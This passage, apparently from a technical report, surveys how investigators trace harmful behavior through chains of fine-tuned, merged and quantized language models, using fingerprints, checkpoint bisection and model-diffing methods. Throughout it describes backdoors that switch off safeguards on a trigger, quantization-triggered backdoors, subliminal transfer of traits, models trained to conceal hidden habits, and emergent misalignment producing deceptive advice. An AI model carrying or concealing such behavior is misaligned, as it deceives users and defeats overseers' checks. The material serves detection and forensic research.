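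Someone could also falsely claim to have planted a secret prompt in another developer's model, after searching for one that makes the model give a certain reply. Chain & Hash, another fingerprinting method, makes this harder by using a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to pick each secret question's reply from a list of 256. The owner asks ten secret questions and needs two correct replies. A model choosing at random from the list would pass about once in 1,500 tests. When Sun and colleagues retested the method, 60 to 90% of the replies survived quantization, at both 8 and 4 bits.

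The operator of a service can interfere with a test that uses a secret prompt without changing the model's weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists changes to the instructions that a service adds to each query as one thing that can weaken a secret prompt. Marks that survive ordinary changes can still fail when someone tries to remove them.

### Several changes and several owners

A real chain may include a fine-tune, a merge and a quantization. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no standard benchmark compared watermarks across realistic combinations of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. None seems to have appeared since. Scharff and colleagues' sequences come closest, but they consist of fine-tunes and two or three rounds of merging, whereas E's history ends with quantization.

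There is better evidence that marks from different owners can coexist. Yamabe and colleagues planted one secret reply in WizardMath and another in Llama 2's chat model, then merged both with a third model that had no mark. Each reply appeared in at least 93% of samples, even when its model made up only 10% of the merge. They also planted 20 replies in one model and merged it in equal parts with another. Seventeen of the replies, including the first one planted, still appeared at least 96% of the time, so a new mark doesn't necessarily overwrite an old one.

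Finding two marks in one model doesn't show how they got there. If model E gave the secret replies planted in both B and C, someone might have merged B and C, or C's maker might have started from B.

Nasery and colleagues also suggest that a developer who shares a model with a limited number of companies could plant a different set of pairs in each copy, then trace a leaked copy to the company that received it. Companies might compare their copies to find and avoid the secret prompts, so the researchers plant each pair in a random selection of copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding companies, they almost always identified at least one of the three once they used more than 2,048 pairs. The method can't work for a public release, where everyone downloads the same file.

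### What a surviving or missing mark can prove

Suppose B's maker trained it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, and E gives the same reply. If the prompt stayed secret and unrelated models don't give that reply, this is strong evidence that E descends from B or from another model with the same mark. A text watermark is weaker evidence that anyone copied weights, because distillation can also pass it on. Yamabe and colleagues think their secret replies would rarely spread this way, since ordinary prompts don't trigger them.

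The reply could help the investigator find B and test a merge without B's update, but like any other proof of ancestry, it doesn't show that the update caused the harm.

An investigator can't tell from the detection rate alone which step weakened a mark. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, detection of the green-list watermark fell to 50% after an equal merge with the unmarked base, and to 52% after 2,500 steps of LoRA training on web text.

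A missing mark may mean that nobody planted one. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques, although a developer might use one without saying so. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that watermarking can't be applied retroactively to models already released or modified by others.

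Even if the developer planted a mark, a negative test may be only weak evidence that a suspect model doesn't descend from the marked one. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, the green-list test missed 78% of the marked model's texts. It finds nothing in 95% of unmarked texts. An investigator who initially put the probability of descent at 50% should therefore lower it only to about 45% after one negative result. If she knew that nobody had modified the model since its release, the same result should lower it to about 1%.

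## Testing each checkpoint in order, and behavior that one step prepares and another reveals

Once an investigator has worked out a model's lineage, the simplest way to find the step that made the model harmful is to run the same behavioral test on every checkpoint she can still obtain and look for a jump in the results.

The test should stay the same for every checkpoint, including the prompts, sampling settings, grading method and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that works this way for text classifiers, which sort text into categories. It saves the test set with a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file, and runs that set on every version. In a pilot covering three successive updates, 16 of 81 comparisons showed a drop large enough to flag, and only one of those 16 came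 after quantization.

### Bisection

A long series of checkpoints can be searched without testing every one. Programmers find the change that introduced a bug with a method called bisection, which *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes for large software systems. They start with an early version known to be good and a late version known to be bad, then test a version in between. If it is bad, it replaces the late version, and if it is good, it replaces the early one. They repeat this until no versions are left in between, and the bad version is then the one that introduced the bug. If each test halves the range, n steps need about log₂(n) tests, so 1,000 steps need about 10.

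Few chains of modifications between strangers are long enough for bisection to reduce the testing by much. With five models, the investigator might as well test them all. Bisection is more useful within a single fine-tune, if the modifier saved hundreds of checkpoints.

Bisection assumes that a behavior stays once it has appeared. Suppose that in a chain of eight steps, step 2 introduces a harmful behavior, a safety fine-tune at step 4 suppresses it, and step 7 brings it back. Bisection tests checkpoints 4 (good), 6 (good) and 7 (bad), and identifies step 7. This result isn't exactly wrong, since the behavior did reappear at step 7, but bisection never tested checkpoint 2, where the behavior first appeared.

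A merged model has several parents, so a chain that includes a merge has no single sequence of checkpoints to test. The investigator can instead work backward from the bad model, testing the parents of each bad model she finds, until she reaches a bad model whose parents are all good. In the invented chain, this search leads from E to D, which was made by merging B and C.

Bisection is also sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 90% of the time, ten tests will all be right only 35% of the time. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes versions that tolerate errors, provided each result is right more than half the time. The number of tests needed still grows only with log₂(n), but it is higher when the tests are less reliable.

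### Telling a jump from chance

Suppose that 3% of one checkpoint's answers are harmful and 7% of the next one's are. Whether this is a real jump depends on the number of prompts. If n is the number of prompts and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the difference measured in standard errors is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, so a rise of 4 points is 1.3 standard errors. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is just under 1 point and the same rise is about 4 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 tests. The investigator can also compare the models prompt by prompt, because both answer the same prompts, and this usually makes the test more sensitive.

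A test can miss a harmful behavior by chance. If a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, about one in 20 tests of 100 prompts will find none. Chance can also produce false jumps in harmful answers between checkpoints. An investigator who compares 20 pairs of neighboring checkpoints at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one, even if nothing changed.

With many checkpoints, examining the whole series can work better than comparing one pair at a time. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM, a standard method for finding where a series shifts, to identify when in training a model begins to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In its simplest form, CUSUM keeps a running total of how far each result lies above or below the overall average. If eight checkpoints score 3, 4, 2, 3, 7, 8, 6 and 7% harmful, the average is 5%, and the running total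 is −2, −3, −6, −8, −6, −3, −2, 0. The total is lowest at the fourth checkpoint, so the shift came between the fourth and the fifth.

Testing with more prompts doesn't remove the variation caused by the random seed used in training, which affects things like the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, repeating each run with five seeds. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. That difference is about 3 standard errors on 440 prompts, although these were the highest and lowest of five runs.

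An investigator comparing two published checkpoints can ignore the random seed, because she is testing the models that exist. The seed matters when she retrains a model without a suspect step to see what would have happened. If a single retrained copy scores 9 points lower, the cause could be the missing step or a different seed, so she needs to train several copies of each version with different seeds.

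Even repeated tests of one model gave different results when its words were chosen with some randomness, as they usually are in practice. Results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Grading errors can also distort the results. The automatic grader used by Fraser and colleagues counted one model's harmless remark about the economy as compliance with a request for insults. If fine-tuning makes a model ramble, a grader like this could record a loss of safety that is partly a loss of competence.

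### Steps that look harmless

Fine-tuning on ordinary data made Fraser and colleagues' two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, fulfill substantially more unsafe requests, with either dataset. But when the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same data, it fulfilled fewer than before, possibly because OpenAI builds safeguards into its fine-tuning service. The effect also varies among models that people actually publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public models related to Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, comparing eight and four of them respectively with their family's instruction-tuned version. They scored how safely each model responded to harmful requests and, separately, how willing it was to answer harmless ones. Some results, in points gained or lost:

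| Model | Apparent purpose | Safety | Willingness to answer harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-instruct (Llama) | coding | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama) | calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | coding | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | training on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |

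A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of its safety. The Llama model for calling software functions lost more safety than the one intended to remove refusals. The Qwen model for calling functions appeared to become much safer, but it also refused far more harmless requests, so it may just have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

On average, the Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety, while the Qwen models gained 0.7. But one of the eight Llama models is the original Llama-3.2-1B, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and it scored 17.5 points lower than the instruction-tuned version. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Another model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored within five points of the original on all four of the study's measures. Its maker may have started from the original, in which case there was no safety training to lose. An investigator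 who compares a model with the wrong parent can blame a modifier for a change that never happened. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, so the averages don't describe public fine-tunes in general.

Earlier steps can also determine how much damage a later step does. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from openly documented training runs and measured how much worse each one became at predicting text. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed fairly constant through most of training, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the researchers' own runs with a small model, the damage after this stage was similar whether the model had trained on 10 billion or 100 billion tokens, so the amount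 of data was not the main cause of the damage.

Later stages changed SmolLM3's sensitivity again. Training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantization, a stage meant to teach reasoning increased it considerably, and the two tuning stages after that reduced it. The released model merges two of these checkpoints, and quantization damaged it less than either one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured prediction and general ability, not safety. Still, the same quantization software can affect two models quite differently because of choices somebody else made earlier.

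### Refusals that came back

Quantization can change a specific behavior, as it did in R1-1776. The AI company Perplexity released this version of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, after training it to stop refusing questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version. They started the model's answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model continue. They then checked whether the model refused requests about each topic it listed, and used the refused topics to search for more.

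The quantized 8-bit copy of R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics, and the unquantized 16-bit version refused none of them. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests and the 8-bit version refused to answer. Perplexity's own service gave similar refusals. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had been running the quantized model, while the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

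This chain violates bisection's assumption that the behavior changes only once. Llama 3.3, the starting point, answered questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's version refused many of them, Perplexity's 16-bit version answered them, and the 8-bit copy refused again. With Llama as the good end and the 8-bit copy as the bad end, bisection would identify DeepSeek's training as the cause if it tested DeepSeek's version first, and quantization if it tested Perplexity's 16-bit version first.

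Most likely, DeepSeek's training introduced the refusals, Perplexity's training suppressed them, and quantization to 8 bits brought them back. Rager and colleagues didn't establish why quantization had this effect. Perhaps Perplexity's fine-tuning had changed many weights by less than the rounding error, so rounding erased part of the change. Someone who tested only the 8-bit copy might have concluded that Perplexity never removed the refusals.

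### Traits that pass through training data

Sometimes a harmful trait comes from a model that isn't among the ancestors whose weights the investigator is testing. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it began naming the cat as its favorite animal.

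Ordinary text can carry a trait as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher's data consisted of faithful paraphrases. Student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18 when the text contradicted it. According to the paper, Cloud and colleagues had also transmitted misaligned behavior, so the effect isn't limited to favorite animals. A modifier could therefore read every line of a dataset, find nothing wrong and still pass on a harmful trait.

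Researchers still disagree about how far this can happen between models with different bases. Cloud and colleagues found it mainly when teacher and student shared a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models, and none transferred in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that small models could pick up a preference from a teacher with a different starting point, training data or architecture.

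The transfer was much weaker in those cases. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain was 35.3 points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's language got worse. When a student trained only on a teacher's text, a teacher from the same base is therefore a much more likely source of the behavior, though transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base.

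The effect also depends on details of training and testing. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished under full fine-tuning and, with LoRA, was strongest at intermediate ranks. But Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a small model, so full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent it. The system prompt also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, students trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% when tested without it. The rate before training was 9%.

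In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained each new student, a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, on filtered numbers generated by the previous model. The original teacher mentioned owls in all its answers, first-generation students in 55.6% and tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The base model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. The researchers had chosen two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so a typical trait might fade faster.

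Without the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, and an investigator who tested them that way would have marked them as clean. But the preference was still there. When Vo and colleagues added the shift in a student's internal activity to the untouched base model, that model began to mention owls, even with no system prompt.

If a chain includes training data written by a model, the list of checkpoints is incomplete. The tenth student inherited its preference through a series of models whose weights it never received. Testing the checkpoints in order would correctly show that the trait arrived with the fine-tune on that data, but not that it came from the model that wrote the data. The modifier may have had no reason to suspect that model.

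The investigator should ask which model wrote the data and test that model too. She can also repeat the fine-tune with data from an otherwise identical teacher that lacks the trait, to see whether the trait still appears. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can detect and block this kind of transfer, but also shows how hard the transfer is to predict. In a summarization task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

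### When the first failing checkpoint is not the source

The refusals in R1-1776 seem to have returned by accident, but someone can also deliberately prepare a model so that a later party triggers the harmful behavior. A model that behaves well can begin to misbehave after somebody else fine-tunes it, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that even a removed behavior may leave an influence that later fine-tuning brings out. Merging models that each pass their own safety tests can produce a harmful one. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that a harmful behavior can be absent at full precision and appear once a user quantizes the model.

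In all three cases, the checkpoint that prepared the behavior passes the test, and the first one to fail comes from the person who activated the behavior, who may have followed a standard recipe in good faith. An investigator who stops at the first failure would accuse the wrong person, and anyone who later built on the earlier checkpoint could run into the same problem.

### Testing at the right precision and swapping one component at a time

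The first remedy is to test every checkpoint in the form in which people use the final model. If users run a 4-bit copy, the investigator should make 4-bit copies of all the earlier models, with the same quantization method and settings, and test those as well. In a made-up example, a base model goes through two fine-tunes, and a third party publishes a 4-bit copy of the result:

| Checkpoint | Harmful answers at 16 bits | Harmful answers at 4 bits |
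|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 3% |
| After the first fine-tune | 2% | 34% |
| After the second fine-tune | 3% | 35% |

The right-hand column shows that the first fine-tune changed the model so that quantizing it makes it harmful. Among the published files, only the 4-bit copy is harmful, so those files alone seem to implicate the person who quantized it. The column doesn't show that anyone intended this effect, because ordinary training can also change how a model responds to quantization.

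The same reasoning applies to the system prompt and the sampling settings. If the final model runs with particular instructions, investigators should test each earlier checkpoint with and without them.

The second remedy is to change one component at a time. To find out whether a late fine-tune introduced a behavior or only activated it, the investigator can run two experiments. In the first, she applies the same fine-tune to another model of the same family that she has reason to trust. In the second, she applies a harmless fine-tune of similar length and settings to the original earlier checkpoint. If the behavior appears only in the first experiment, the late fine-tune probably introduced it. If it appears only in the second, the earlier checkpoint was probably already prepared, and almost any fine-tune might have activated the behavior. If it appears in neither, the behavior may need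 both the original checkpoint and the original fine-tune.

Fraser and colleagues' study includes a swap of this kind. To test whether fine-tuning makes models less safe because of the training content or because of the process itself, they kept the questions and procedure but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, so the content seems to have caused most of the original increase. They also warn that it is easy to change two things by accident. For example, a larger dataset means more training updates if the number of passes through the data stays the same.

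*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a stricter version for a developer's own training run. The researcher returns to a saved checkpoint, changes specific batches of data, and reruns training from there with everything else unchanged. Like AA-Score, this method needs training records that someone outside the developer is unlikely to have.

Whether an investigator can repeat a step on a different model depends on the kind of step and what the modifier published. She can redo a merge with different parents if she has their weights and the recipe, and she can usually repeat a quantization with public software. If the modifier published a LoRA adapter as a separate file, she can attach it to another model with matching dimensions. But if he published only the finished weights and not the training data, she can't repeat his fine-tune. She can still fine-tune the previous checkpoint on other data,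 and if the behavior appears, that may show the checkpoint was already prepared for it. If the behavior doesn't appear, she can't tell without the original data whether the modifier introduced it or happened to activate something an earlier step had prepared.

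## Experiments that read what a modification changed

Testing checkpoints in order works only if the investigator knows roughly what to test for. If a step made a model harmful only when a secret phrase appears, or only on a subject nobody thought to ask about, every checkpoint could pass. In model diffing, the investigator first compares the checkpoints before and after a step to find what changed, then uses the differences to decide which prompts to try. She can compare the weights, the outputs or the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. These comparisons assume that she has already found the right parent.

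### Directions in the weight difference

A weight difference can have millions of entries, but fine-tuning often concentrates its effect in a few directions. Singular value decomposition finds them by writing ΔW as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the matrix's input, the u paired with it is a direction in the output, and σ is the strength of the link between them. The pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest. If σ₁ is 3 and σ₂ is 0.1, an input of length 1 along v₁ gives an output shifted from the parent's by 3 along u₁, while an input of the same length along v₂ gives a shift of only 0.1 along u₂.

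*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the strongest directions to flag unusual prompts. Its method, Weight Watch, takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations. It then flags any later prompt that falls outside any of these ranges. After a large number n of ordinary prompts, the next ordinary prompt has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

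The researchers tested this method on models with backdoors that switch off the safeguards when a trigger appears. Across nine setups, it flagged 93 to 100% of prompts containing the trigger the first time they appeared, with a false positive rate below 1%. For three models whose developers had trained them to forget a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about that subject.

Weight Watch doesn't need examples of the trigger, because the directions come from ΔW. In one case study, a standard way of grouping activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when it had 313 triggered examples, but failed when it had 10. However, Weight Watch can only flag a trigger once someone has used it. It therefore suits an investigator who has logs from around the time of the harm and can run them through the model to see which prompts activate a direction that the suspect step strengthened.

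She can also test whether a direction matters by removing it. If a is an activation and u is a direction of length 1, then a − (a·u)u is the same activation with its component along u removed. If the harmful answers stop, they depended on that direction. The parent model may have used the direction too, so removing it can do more than undo the step. The test also doesn't show whether the step introduced the behavior or unmasked it, because removing the right direction might also bring back refusals that the step had removed.

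### Turning directions into words

Directions are hard for people to read, but they can be converted into words. A language model multiplies its last internal state by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Applying the same matrix to a direction from ΔW shows which tokens that direction favors. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) improve on this by also estimating how the later layers would change the direction. They tested the method on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

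That score is useful for comparing methods, but an investigator wouldn't know in advance which word to look for. The study's controls are more informative about false accusations. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one, the method ranked the trigger near the top because the model had learned to recognize it, whether or not the model responded harmfully. The study also compared methods that read activations and outputs, and every type missed some backdoors built to evade it.

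A language model can also read what a modification changed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model one page listing the tokens that ΔW affected most and a short description of the fine-tune's stated purpose. The fine-tuned models wrote code, and the main backdoor made that code send web requests to the wrong host. The reading model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. When the description stated that the new host was intended, the reading model flagged only one of the 47. Comparing a change with its stated purpose may help an investigator distinguish a modifier who announced the change from one who hid it.

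The reader also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. At that rate, checking ten harmless steps in a chain would carry about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. The method missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters and all 12 that changed a single character of the host name. The models were very small, with 270 million parameters, although a brief repeat with a 1-billion-parameter model went well.

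### Comparing an update with known harmful ones

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, skip the interpretation and ask whether an unknown update resembles updates whose purpose is known. Their method is called TRACE. They start by fine-tuning copies of the parent for three purposes: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, and doing harmless tasks such as math and coding. They average the weight differences within each group. Let μ_C be the average for harmful compliance, and μ_N the midpoint between the averages for refusals and harmless tasks. The method then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the unknown update:

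ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C and γ_N at least 0

The harmfulness score is the harmful part's share of the mixture:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the best fit has γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9, then s_H is 0.25. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful. On one Qwen model, the average score was 0.10 when none of the examples were harmful and 0.85 when all of them were.

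The main experiment used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 19 data mixtures whose share of harmful examples ranged from none to all. They ran each mixture ten times, which produced 760 checkpoints in total. Within each model, the rank correlation between the harmful share and s_H was between 0.986 and 0.992.

Safety training also contains harmful requests, so a high score might have reflected only that the model had seen such requests. To check this, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same prompts, in the same order, with the same random seed and settings. The only difference was that one model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse them. As the share of harmful prompts increased, the score rose in the models that learned to comply and generally fell in those that learned to refuse.

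The table shows how well TRACE and some alternatives separated harmful fine-tunes from others, as AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Method | Same kind of data as the references | Matched prompts | Harmful data from another source | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Weight Watch, adapted | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
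| Change in activations on 30 fixed prompts | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The perfect scores in the last two columns come from tests in which at least 5% of the harmful models' training examples were harmful. Against harmless fine-tunes, TRACE's AUROC fell from 0.995 when 5% of the examples were harmful to 0.84 at 2% and 0.72 at 1%, though in a run with 100 examples, 1% is a single example. The low scores for Weight Watch don't contradict its earlier results, because it was designed to flag prompts, not to score whole models, and Bao and colleagues had to adapt it to fine-tunes that changed different matrices from the ones it normally reads.

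TRACE did much worse on backdoors. Its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually rated a backdoored model as less harmful than a clean one. Adding examples of the same backdoor to the references raised the AUROC to 0.72. The method can therefore miss a type of harm that the investigator didn't think to include in the references.

The score is also better at showing what kind of training took place than how dangerous the result is. Across 300 checkpoints, its correlation with how often standard attacks got harmful answers ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model. After the researchers controlled for the type and amount of training, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18.

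An investigator could use TRACE without knowing much about the modifier's methods. LoRA references correctly ordered most full fine-tunes, and four to eight reference runs per purpose worked nearly as well as sixteen. The investigator would still have to train the references on the suspect model's parent. In the four-party chain, the same references could be used for B and C, because both started from A.

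### Traces on unrelated text

Earlier work on model diffing often compared activations feature by feature. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary of features from both models' activations. If a feature is strong in the later model and nearly absent from the earlier one, the step may have added it. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that such differences can come partly from how researchers trained the dictionary. In a toy model whose features were known, changing the number of dictionary entries and features made one apparent difference disappear.

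Finding a feature in the later model doesn't show that the fine-tuning put it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one approach to this problem, which is to change the model and the data in separate stages and track how each change affects the feature dictionary. This requires the fine-tuning data. The survey also notes that researchers have strengthened or weakened individual features to find which ones cause misaligned behavior. This gives better evidence than a comparison alone.

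A much simpler comparison can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and looked only at the first five tokens of each. At each position, they subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and averaged the differences across the texts. The averages reflected the fine-tuning data even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, converting the difference into tokens gave words such as "culinary". When they added a scaled-up difference back into the model as it wrote, it answered unrelated requests in the style of its training data.

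They tested the method on 33 models with known, narrow training. An AI agent that could see the method's results and send five prompts to each model identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. One of the 33 was a subliminal-learning student that had acquired a preference for cats, which the agent identified from the activation differences without sending any prompts.

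The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a model can predict them slightly better by always favoring cake. To test this, the researchers replaced the later model's activity along the trace with the earlier model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

The method should therefore work less well on training with no single theme, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of training text and unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 on the five-point grading scale. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

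### Differences in the output scores

*Diff Mining*, by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), copes better with diluted training. It compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = score after the step − score before it

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The suggested settings use 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. A token that the step made slightly more likely everywhere can rank high overall even if the model almost never writes it.

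The method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every dilution level tested, up to two unrelated texts per training text. It needs only the output scores, so it could work through a service that reveals the scores for all tokens, if both models use the same tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate two subjects within one fine-tune, using a standard method for finding topics in documents that groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. This method might help an investigator notice that a difference reflects several kinds of training, but it wouldn't show whether one party or several did the training.

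A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, which the model had also been trained to conceal. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the habits. The choice of text mattered, since a habit of mentioning colors in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text. The researchers matched tokens to habits using the full list, which a real investigator wouldn't have. An investigator who saw "chocolate" could at least think to ask the model for recipes, but from "Kotlin", a programming language, she would learn only where to start looking.

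### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to get a fine-tuned model to describe in plain language what its fine-tuning changed. For their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, they make thousands of fine-tunes of one parent model, each with a known subject. They then train a single extra LoRA adapter so that each fine-tune, with the adapter attached, correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" If the adapter has learned something general, it should also work on a fine-tune that was not used to train it.

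In the first test, each fine-tune made the model bring up a particular subject whenever the prompt began with a secret code. After training on 4,660 of these fine-tunes, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 on 100 new ones with a Qwen model. Without the adapter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when asked the same question. The adapter didn't need the secret code, and it still worked with a different kind of trigger.

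It did much worse on other tasks. The adapter trained on hidden subjects scored only 1.25 when asked to summarize what a model had learned from news stories, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden subjects. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the subject, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that working backward from a behavior to its trigger may be harder than describing the behavior, just as guessing a password is harder than reading what a program does once someone enters it.

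Knowing only the subject of a change may be enough to attribute the behavior to a step, especially if the investigator already has a harmful conversation that contains the trigger. But she would have to make thousands of labeled fine-tunes of the right parent model, and they would have to resemble a change she hasn't identified yet.

### From unsafe behavior to training examples

If the modifier discloses the training data, the investigator can look for the examples responsible. This is difficult when the harm has no obvious connection to the data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models began giving malicious advice and acting deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models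 trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use gradients to connect training examples to harmful answers. An example's gradient gives the direction in which it would push the weights. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, calculates a gradient for each training example and another for each harmful answer. It scores a training example by taking the dot product of its gradient with that of each harmful answer and averaging the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and a harmful answer has the gradient (3, 1). A training example with the gradient (2, 0) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so it pushes the model toward that answer. One with the gradient (−1, 2) scores −1 and pushes slightly away from it. To save time, the method uses only the last four blocks of the model and compresses the gradients.

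The researchers tested it on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code, using harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, too low to identify individual examples. Averages over thousands of examples could still show a clear difference between two datasets, but in a real chain the datasets would also differ in many other ways.

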